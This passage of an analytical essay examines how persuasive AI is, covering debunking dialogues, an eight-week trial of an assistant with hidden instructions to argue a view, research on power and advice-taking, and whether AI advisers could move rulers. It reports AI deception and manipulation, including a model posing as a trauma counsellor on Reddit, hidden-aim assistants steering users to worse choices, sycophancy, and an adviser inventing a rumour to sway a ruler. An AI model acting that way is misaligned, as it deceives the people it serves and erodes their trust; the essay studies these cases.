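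Among people who were unsure about a theory, by contrast, three newer models lowered belief by more than GPT-4o had, though this comparison is also between separate experiments. Better arguments may make more difference to undecided people than to firm believers, which would explain both sets of results, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning both groups to older and newer models.

### Arguments for a ceiling

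If AI persuades by supplying more information, the reader's time and attention limit how persuasive it can become. In the experiments with debaters, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Three times as much would take an average reader more than 20 minutes, and few people would absorb it all. Extra claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, or 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the rate in the 2025 experiments.

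A second limit is the available evidence. Once a model has given someone the best reasons to doubt that the moon landing was faked, a more intelligent model has little to add. It might explain the reasons more clearly, but it can't make them stronger without misleading people. This could be why GPT-5.2 did no better than its predecessor. A model has even less to offer people who already know the arguments, which fits the small effects in the American presidential election and the AI's smaller lead with well-informed participants. A much more capable system might find new evidence, for example by searching archives that no historian has had time to read, but this would help only where such evidence exists.

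People's existing beliefs also limit persuasion, since someone who has good reasons for an opinion, or thinks they do, may sensibly change it only slightly after one conversation. Simon thinks persuasiveness is the easy part, and that the difficulty of getting people's attention and then changing a view they already hold will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

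The small differences between human persuaders support this view. Elite debaters with years of practice and a day's paid research moved opinions only 3.6 points further than ordinary survey participants who had not prepared. In chess, the weaker player would almost never win with a skill gap that large. Persuasion in a short conversation seems to depend much more on the listener and the topic, which leaves less room for a superhuman persuader to stand out.

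### Arguments against one

Most believers still leaned towards their theory after a debunking dialogue, so a better persuader would have room to change many more minds. The results so far also come mostly from single typed conversations between strangers. If there is a limit to how far anyone can shift a belief in 15 minutes, it might not apply to an adviser who works with someone every day for years.

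Over a long relationship, an AI could build up a record of being right, which the person could check against events. It could also return to a subject when circumstances changed, and repeat or extend its arguments before their effect wore off. Researchers have only begun to study this. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI in four waves, and notes that most earlier studies treated attitude change as a single end point. Repetition matters because the effect decayed so much in the debaters' experiments, but those experiments don't show whether repetition works. The tenth conversation might add as much as the first, or the person might get used to the AI's arguments.

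Such an adviser would also know the person far better than the models in the personalisation tests, which were given only a few survey answers. An AI with years of someone's letters, decisions and second thoughts might work out which arguments they take seriously and which doubts they already have. No experiment has come close to testing this, so the small benefit of personalisation found so far is only weak evidence that deeper knowledge of a person wouldn't make an AI more persuasive.

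People also differ in whom they find convincing, whether a blunt general or a gentle priest. An AI that could recognise and adopt the style that suits each listener might persuade better than any human, even if no human persuader is much better than the rest on average. However, in the debaters' experiments humans could choose their own approach, and those who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

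Experiments may also miss abilities that models already have. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, paid raters judged written arguments and placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly had it post on the forum, where its success at changing minds put it at about the 98th percentile. The different measures may explain part of the gap. The model also lied about its identity, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor, a tactic that would not work for an adviser known to be an AI.

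Even so, Linch doubts that current models match professionals at persuasion in general, which includes building relationships and spreading ideas as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess is that they fall between a typical person and a typical professional, mainly because AI persuasion has had so little visible effect on the world. That evidence is indirect, because a model could be persuasive and still have little effect if few people used it to persuade others or few listened. The AI that Velez and colleagues tested also had to slip its arguments into other conversations, so an AI adviser whose user regularly asked for its honest opinion would have a much better opportunity to persuade.

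## Whether such conversations happen outside studies

Almost every trial of AI persuasion measures what happens after a conversation has started. Researchers recruit people, pay them and open a chat window on a chosen topic. Participants then tend to keep talking. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they could stop after two turns but took about seven on average.

Outside a study, the overall effect also depends on how many people have the conversation. If a debunking dialogue lowers belief by 13 points but only one believer in a hundred has one, average belief among believers falls by 0.13 points.

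Few people seem to accept when a stranger offers them a conversation with an AI about politics. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature article in *Science*, describes Facebook advertisements in which Yale researchers offered people a dollar for such a conversation. The advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them completed at least two rounds of conversation.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

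Many people already talk to a chatbot every day, so an AI might be able to bring up politics while helping them with something else, without first inviting them to a political discussion. To test this, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited people to use it.

In the summer of 2026, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant. They could import their preferences from the AI they normally used, and the researchers paid them to do weekly tasks with the assistant, such as planning trips. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

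In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, they paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject. The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The control group (1,106) and the overt group (632) had the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, the overt group had one conversation with a chatbot meant to change their view of basic income, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

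Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. American politicians rarely discuss it, and it appeals to some people in both parties. It also fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation, which are much more common than conversations about divisive issues such as abortion (0.04% of conversations on the platform) and immigration (0.3%).

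The assistant had hidden instructions to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. It did so less often than the researchers had expected, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention basic income at least once, but it came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

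Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (confidence interval about zero to 0.07). One overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. Support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the overt conversation. After stealth persuasion, it shifted by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

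### Why stealth persuasion did so little

Low exposure explains part of the gap. If the 40% who never saw a mention of basic income were unaffected, the whole effect came from the other 60%:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations per exposed person

That is still only about a sixth of the overt effect. If each exposed person had moved by 0.36, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.22.

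Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure, because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for its assigned side. They also looked separately at people who, within a day of the final survey, had a conversation where the subject could have come up.

| Whose opinions | Estimated shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
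| People who saw any mention of basic income | about 0.06 |
| People who heard the intended argument | 0.068 |
| People who heard the intended argument, among those with a recent opening for it | 0.14 |
| Everyone in the overt group | 0.36 |

The fourth figure is the least certain, because the researchers did not plan that analysis and who it included depended on how people used the chatbot. But it suggests that timing matters. The overt group gave their opinions straight after their conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Some of the tenfold difference may therefore be because the stealth effect had more time to fade. Another survey, planned for four weeks later, would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

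Brevity probably explains much of the rest. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. They also came up while the person was thinking about something else, and gave them little reason to reconsider their opinion. When the assistant argued against basic income, it often weakened its arguments by acknowledging the benefits first.

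More frequent persuasive conversations did not seem to change opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of people for whom it was predicted to come up most often averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Both averages are too low to show much about the effect of daily repetition.

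The same two models had shifted opinions in a separate experiment before the launch, so a lack of persuasive ability can't explain the result. A single conversation devoted to basic income moved opinions on it by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the two groups trusted the assistant about equally, so most people probably noticed little.

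### A hidden aim in a conversation about the topic

An earlier test on the same platform helps separate the effect of secrecy from that of brevity. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and instructions to give the rest a balanced account.

The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03, which could be due to chance. Opinions changed most on whether heavy use harms young people and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful.

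An AI with a hidden aim can therefore persuade people when the whole conversation is about the topic. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.36 for basic income, because the subject was different and the comparison group also heard the case for social media. The researchers had not preregistered this test either. Still, the result suggests that the main difficulty in the eight-week experiment was getting people to spend time on the subject.

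### The gap between laboratory and world

Researchers disagree about how much the laboratory results matter if so few people have these conversations. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have already agreed to pay attention and tend to treat the AI as a trusted source. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in the experiments, its effects should be visible by now.

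Tadepalli looks for such conversations in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily and, in key races, did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about dialogues, because the AI was used to make advertisements, not to converse with voters. An effect of half a point could also go unnoticed among the other influences on an election. Tadepalli's other main example, foreign propaganda operations that used ChatGPT and reached almost nobody, mostly involved social media posts.

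The most relevant example is a campaign that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. The campaign's difficulty was getting replies, which came from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, much longer than the conversations in most experiments.

Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments can't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, because participants in the conspiracy experiments signed up without knowing the subject, and many rated their belief in their theory at or near 100.

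The cost of reaching people reduces AI's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that, with that cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. But a campaign can't buy more conversations as easily as it buys more airtime, so the researchers conclude that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy.

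Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI's influence, whether helpful or harmful. It makes conspiracy believers less likely to talk to a chatbot that could help them, just as it makes voters less likely to talk to a manipulative one.

Linch, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), adds another sign of the gap: people whose jobs depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office workers, while programmers adopted it very quickly once it was good at their work. Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future, including in skills such as building relationships and leading movements. An AI with those skills might be able to get people's attention as well as win arguments with them.

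The eight-week experiment is some evidence that familiarity alone will not close the gap. People had used the assistant for a month before it tried to persuade them, and it then had two months of opportunities to do so. Those who trusted it more shifted slightly more (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but this difference could easily be chance. However, three months is short compared with several years of use, and the assistant was never allowed to argue its case properly.

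### Warning people about persuasion

AI persuasion could have an even smaller effect if people who do pay attention can protect themselves with little effort. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone may have prompted them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

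In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

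The warnings may have prevented more than 48% of the real persuasion. Most people heard arguments against their initial view, so regression to the mean would have moved their ratings toward the AI's position even without persuasion, and a warning can't prevent that.

Some people in the second experiment were also told which side the AI would take. This had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning, perhaps because the AI's first message made its side obvious. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington suggesting that people who know more about how AI models work are harder for them to persuade.

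Orchinik and Rand did not test whether a warning also makes a truthful AI less persuasive. Disclosing the AI's aim did not detectably reduce the effect of the debunking dialogues, but that disclosure did not suggest that the AI might be biased. If general warnings make people resist good and bad arguments alike, anyone who wanted to protect a false belief could use such warnings against an honest adviser.

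### People who ask for advice

Attention is much less of a problem when the user starts the conversation, but political requests are usually rare. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections and voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

Such conversations become more common when people have a decision to make. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, which voters often know little about. People seem to ask for advice mainly where they have no firm opinion, which is also where AI had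 the most influence in the Massachusetts psychedelics experiment.

People who ask an AI for help can be easy to steer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss everyday decisions with an AI, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In the published version, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the manipulative AIs increased preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of the people they advised still called them helpful.

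These participants had no long-standing commitment to any of the options, and people who ask for advice may not act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

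People with entrenched beliefs have less reason to ask an AI about them, because they don't think they have a decision to make. The AI can wait for them to raise the subject, which they may never do. It can also ask whether they are willing to discuss it, but those who agree will tend to be the ones already open to changing their minds. If it slips in arguments without asking, it can reach the others too, but only with brief remarks, and it may lose the trust of anyone who notices.

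The stealth group had dozens of conversations with their assistant, but it had very little influence on their views about a subject they had not chosen to discuss. An assistant that people consult every day would have far more opportunities to persuade them than a stranger sending text messages. But people who trust its help with budgets or travel may not trust its views on their deepest convictions unless they are willing to hear those views.

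## Whether a committed ruler would listen

In the debunking trials, people agreed to take part before they knew the subject. Researchers chose the model, wrote its instructions and paid participants to finish. A ruler controls all of this, and can choose a model whose answers fit their outlook, consult it only about matters such as harvests and railways, and end the conversation when it turns to a painful subject.

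A ruler may also have imprisoned thousands of people because of a belief. Giving up the belief would mean admitting that they suffered for nothing, and could turn allies against the ruler.

In small-scale tests, psychologists have mostly found that power makes people less keen to get good advice. One might expect the opposite, since a ruler with false beliefs can lose a war.

### Power and the use of advice

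See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, asked people to estimate something, showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. They measured how far people moved with a ratio called the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses $20, sees an adviser's guess of $30 and settles on $22 has closed $2 of the $10 gap, a weight of 0.2. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

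To make some participants feel powerful, the researchers had them write for a few minutes about a time when they controlled or evaluated other people. Others wrote about a time when someone had power over them, and a control group wrote about recent meals. Among 254 adults who guessed the value of coins in jars, the average weight given to advice was 0.19 for those who recalled having power, 0.28 for those who recalled lacking it, and 0.26 for the control group. The advice was correct to the nearest dollar, so everyone would have done better to adopt it, although they had no way of knowing that.

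In a similar experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees. Those who recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the other group. Recalling power also made them more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than the other group's, and this confidence seems to explain part of why they gave advice less weight. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

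See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. Co-workers rated those with more power at work as slightly less open to advice. This link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the person seemed. Without these adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero.

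*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used the same kind of writing task and counted how often people completely ignored advice.

| Source of the advice | People in the experiment | Ignored by those who recalled power | Ignored by those who recalled lacking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random earlier participant | 107 | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| An adviser without practice | 132 | 67.7% | 23.3% |
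| An adviser with practice | 132 (same experiment) | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| An average performer | 199 | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| One of the top 5% of performers | 199 (same experiment) | 56.0% | 6.7% |

People who recalled lacking power listened more to better advisers, while those who recalled having it ignored good and mediocre advisers about equally. Tost and colleagues think powerful people see an expert as a rival. In a final experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power. Those who expected to compete with an expert adviser later in the session ignored the advice 38.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate.

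These effects are much larger than the ones See and colleagues found. Both teams used jars of coins, but recalling power instead of powerlessness lowered the weight on advice by 0.49 in this experiment (from 0.63 to 0.14) and by 0.09 in See and colleagues' experiment. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies. That doesn't show anything wrong with these data, but the estimates from See and colleagues are a safer guide.

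On those estimates, feeling powerful makes people only a little less open to advice. But the effect on a ruler could be far larger, because ruling a country for 20 years is very different from spending a few minutes remembering having power, and nobody in these experiments was attached to their guess about the coins.

### Why rulers hear so little of the truth

Power also affects what other people are willing to say. Tost, Gino and Larrick's *When Power Makes Others Speechless* found that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the person formally held the position of leader, because the effect depended on others giving way. The evidence is thin. The first of the three studies used 20 teams of students on a simulated Mount Everest expedition, according to the Institute for PR's *Power, Leadership Communication,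 and Organizational Culture*.

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains similar behaviour without assuming that anyone is timid. In its model, a manager can't check a subordinate's findings and so judges them against the manager's own impression. The subordinate gains by guessing that impression and shading the report towards it. Suppose a ruler expects a harvest of 10 million tonnes and an inspector finds only 6 million. The inspector might report 8 million, and the ruler would never learn how bad the harvest was. A fixed salary would remove the reason to shade the report, but also the reason to work hard to find out the truth.

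Fear makes the problem worse. The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to criticise, so the ruler can't tell how much of their support is real. Further repression silences opponents but leaves the ruler even less informed. Ronald Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why many rulers don't hire better advisers. A competent vizier, or chief minister, can judge when a plot is likely to succeed, and so when to join one. A mediocre vizier can't, which makes him safer to keep. In their model, weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to choose loyalty over competence, even though they may need good advice the most.

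These are all theoretical models. They show why a ruler might be badly informed, but they don't measure how badly informed real rulers are.

### What an AI adviser would change

An AI has no career, family or fortune for a ruler to threaten, and it can give bad news in private as often as the ruler asks for it. It is also not a rival for power, provided its developers have built it without ambitions of its own. If powerful people ignore experts because they see them as rivals, they might listen more to an AI, although the debunking trials found no advantage when people knew they were talking to one.

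The yes-man problem can return as sycophancy in AI models. Developers who reward a model for pleasing users judge it much as Prendergast's manager judges a subordinate, so the model could flatter a ruler without being afraid of anyone.

An honest AI may also be given false information. If inspectors exaggerate the harvest, an AI that relies on their figures will repeat the error. It could compare the figures with satellite images or grain prices and point out any mismatch, which few officials would dare to do. It would have much more trouble finding out what citizens think when they are afraid to speak.

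The trade-off between loyalty and competence would also remain. An AI that understood the ruler's weaknesses could do great damage if it secretly served a foreign government or the company that built it. A suspicious ruler might choose a less capable system, or have a more capable one altered.

### Hopes for AI-assisted reflection

If a ruler did listen to honest advice from an AI, it could help with moral questions as well as factual ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers how advice from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might affect moral thinking. Much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. An AI could look for both, and could raise arguments that no human had thought of. Some readers of drafts of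 the essay believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and pursuing it.

Enormous wealth might help as well. A ruler with 20 palaces gains little from another, so even a weak wish to do good could determine where most of the money goes. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth might earn in a year. Some selfish desires, such as wanting ever more shrines to oneself, also have no limit.

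MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that good advice would be enough. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. People may also dislike the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that years of moral thought would convince them to spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. And an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them today. The two writers compare presenting such an argument now to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

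In an interview recorded in February 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill told Rob Wiblin that AI systems will advise heads of state and that people will trust such advisers more over time. He wants developers to train these systems to help users reflect on their values and consider other people, without promoting a particular moral view. But he thinks someone with total power is less likely to reflect well, because people tend to improve their values by dealing with others. The people who gain such power are also not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show.

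A participant in the discussion *How to make the future better* accepts this about the past but thinks AI could change who takes power. A takeover that relied on AI might require less will to dominate and more technical foresight, so the ruler's values might be no worse than average. Even then, the ruler would no longer have to defend their views against equals. An AI adviser could replace some of that debate if the ruler let it disagree.

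*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes a kind of persuasion that needs no moral reflection. Damon Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. The main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the US Senate by learning what each senator wanted and arranging trades. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, and senators who got a better seat owed him a favour. An AI could search for such deals on a far larger scale.

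Binder writes about persuasion in general, but the idea could apply to rulers. A ruler who keeps political prisoners mainly for fear of being overthrown might release them in return for a credible guarantee of safety. But a ruler who wants the prisoners to suffer for its own sake may not accept any deal. Offers of ordinary benefits can also anger people who hold a value sacred. Binder also warns that an AI that arranges everyone's deals could become dangerously powerful, even if each deal benefits the people who make it.

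### Why a fanatic might refuse to reflect

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the role of fanatics in past and possible future atrocities, gives much less reason for hope. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any violence for the cause. Fanatics see doubt as evil as well as mistaken, so they would take an adviser's request to reconsider as a request to betray the cause.

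The essay also questions whether it would help to build an AI that served people's idealised preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were more like the person they wish to be. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. The essay imagines a theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his wishes might spare him that and change the world to match his beliefs instead.

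This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how a real leader would react. The AI in it also gives the leader what he most wants, but an adviser committed to honesty might tell him the truth anyway. The leader's past choices are only weak evidence of how he would respond to a good argument if everyone who could have made one was dead or afraid.

The essay itself leaves some room for persuasion, since it describes many fanatics as capable of reform and notes that fanatical movements include opportunists who never believed the doctrine. Fanatical regimes have also allowed clear thinking in areas that matter for their power, which helped the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons. The ruler of such a regime might welcome an AI's advice on missiles but forbid it to discuss the doctrine.

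Sincere reflection could also lead a ruler to a terrible conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People differ in which arguments they find convincing, how much they trust their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their current views. They could correct every factual mistake and still disagree. David Althaus suggests that ultimate values may matter more in future disputes, because a very rich society would have less reason to argue about how to create jobs.

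This objection is weaker if the aim is modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether reflection would lead people to a nearly ideal future, which would require them to agree on many obscure questions. Persuading a ruler to stop torturing prisoners requires much less agreement, and people with very different values already oppose torture.

### Taking a doctrine apart

Suppose a ruler holds 50,000 people from a northern province in prison camps. The official doctrine is that a secret network in the province blew up a railway bridge, that the camps prevent further attacks, and that the nation's greatness matters more than the life of anyone in it. An AI adviser would need to approach each of these claims differently.

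| Part of the doctrine | Kind of claim | What an AI could do | Closest evidence from the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret network blew up the bridge | Factual | Explain engineers' evidence that the metal had cracked | Dialogues lowered belief in ordinary conspiracy theories by about 12 to 17 points, and in theories tied to group identity by 4 to 13 |
| The camps prevent attacks | What a policy achieves | Compare attacks before and after the camps opened, and in similar provinces | AI shifted opinions on policies by about 9 to 13 points, but most of the effect faded within months |
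| The nation's greatness matters more than any life | Ultimate value | Ask what makes a nation great, and point out conflicts with other things the ruler values | None of the trials shows a lasting change in an ultimate value |

The trials offer most hope for the factual claim, but a typical change might not free a single prisoner. Suppose the ruler's confidence in the plot falls from 90% to 77%, and the ruler thinks that leaving real plotters free would be nine times as bad as imprisoning innocent people. If *p* is the probability that the plot is real, keeping the camps open still seems better to the ruler whenever

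9 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true for any *p* above 10%. The AI would have to make the ruler almost certain that there was no plot. The figure of nine comes from the ruler's values, so those values determine how much evidence it would take to change the policy.

A ruler may be more willing to hear that a policy is failing, because failure threatens their aims. An AI might show that the camps cause attacks by driving prisoners' relatives to join the rebels. The ruler could then close the camps without giving up any of the doctrine about national greatness. But the same evidence could instead lead them to adopt quieter, more effective repression.

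Changing the ruler's ultimate value would protect people in situations nobody had foreseen, but this change has the least evidence behind it. The ruler might never have asked whether a nation can be great if its people live in fear. But in the trials, people mostly changed their judgments about particular cases, and the one shift in their priorities had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

### From advice to action

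For an AI conversation to change what a ruler does, the ruler has to seek its advice on the doctrine, hear an honest answer, be moved by it, stay moved, and act. Each step depends on the one before, so the overall probability is a product, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(acts) = P(seeks) × P(hears | seeks) × P(moved | hears) × P(stays moved | moved) × P(acts | stays moved)

The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They are not estimates for any real ruler.

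| Step | Illustrative probability | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks advice on the doctrine | 0.4 | None for rulers; ordinary users seldom raise such subjects |
| Hears an honest answer | 0.5 | Only indirect evidence, from the experiments on power |
| Is moved to doubt the doctrine | 0.25 | Roughly a quarter of conspiracy believers ended below the midpoint |
| Stays moved | 0.5 | Nearly all of the effect lasted two months for conspiracy theories; about 15% lasted ten months for policy opinions |
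| Acts on the change | 0.4 | Very little, and only for small actions such as signing a petition |

The product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01, or 1%. A perfectly persuasive AI would raise the third figure to 1 and the product to only 4%. Greater persuasive skill can't help with a ruler who never asks, or one who privately changes their mind but is too afraid of the army to act. A more capable AI might also improve other steps, for instance by giving such good economic advice that the ruler starts to consult it about everything.

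Each figure also applies only to people who have reached that step. A ruler who asks for honest criticism is probably easier to persuade than one who doesn't, so the 0.25 shouldn't be used for rulers in general. It comes from volunteers and may be much too high even for rulers who listen.

An adviser who is always available gets more than one chance. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of success, 50 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success. But the conversations wouldn't be independent. If 60% of rulers would never ask about the doctrine, the other 40% would each need a 2.5% chance per conversation to keep the average at 1%, and the overall chance after 50 would be about 29%. It could never exceed 40%, however many conversations followed.

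### Prompting reflection or manipulating the ruler

An adviser can improve a ruler's conduct without making the ruler reflect. Suppose a ruler is about to have 200 prisoners shot for treason. An honest adviser might show that half of them were abroad when the crime took place, and ask whether the ruler would still give the order if the accusation were false. A manipulative adviser might invent a rumour that the army will mutiny if the executions go ahead. Either might save the prisoners, but the rumour would leave the ruler just as willing to shoot people once the army seemed loyal.

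If the army really was close to mutiny, telling the ruler would be honest. That would be an appeal to interests of the kind Binder describes, and it might not change the ruler's values either. The invented rumour is manipulative because it works only while the ruler doesn't know where it came from. A ruler who learned why the AI had mentioned the prisoners' alibis would still have the alibis to consider. But an adviser that says only true things can still be dishonest, because it can mislead by choosing which ones to mention.

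Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note, recommends that an AI point out important considerations without applying pressure or pushing an agenda. Its author found that leading models did this less often than they should. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* adds that when an AI acts for the good of society without being asked, its aims should be uncontroversial, because otherwise the companies that build AI could gain too much influence. One way to choose those aims would be to ask what users as a whole want.

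That standard is hard to apply to a ruler. If the ruler is the only user who counts, the AI is not allowed to do anything the ruler objects to. If the prisoners count too, the ruler can reasonably complain that the AI is working for someone else.

Some people would accept manipulation in a case like this, just as many think it right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. But developers would have to build a model that would deceive its user whenever it judged the result good enough, and it might also deceive people who aren't tyrants. It could also misjudge which results were good. And if the ruler discovered that the AI had invented even one rumour, they would have good reason to doubt its accurate warnings too.

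## Whether a ruler would retrain the adviser

If an AI adviser keeps reporting that the prison camps are failing, the ruler who owns it can ignore the reports, or have the adviser altered so that it drops the subject or defends the camps. Owners have four main ways to change an adviser's answers.

| Method | What it takes | How other people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another model | A suitable alternative and time to move to it | Usually obvious to anyone who works with the adviser |
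| Rewrite the system prompt | A few sentences of ordinary language and a few minutes | The owner publishes the prompt, or the answers change abruptly |
| Restrict its sources | A list of banned sources, or a filter that blocks some answers | Gaps in what it mentions, which are easy to miss |
| Post-train it | Training data, computing power, specialists and access to the weights | Careful testing, because nobody can read opinions directly from the weights |

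Switching to another model takes the least technical skill. A ruler can shape the advice without training anything by trying ten models and keeping the most agreeable one. Governments can also drop a supplier by order. In early 2026 the US government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the law firm Burr & Forman's briefing *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, this followed a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute concerned terms of use, not the model's opinions, but a ruler could drop a model for unwelcome advice in the same way.

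### Grok in May and July 2025

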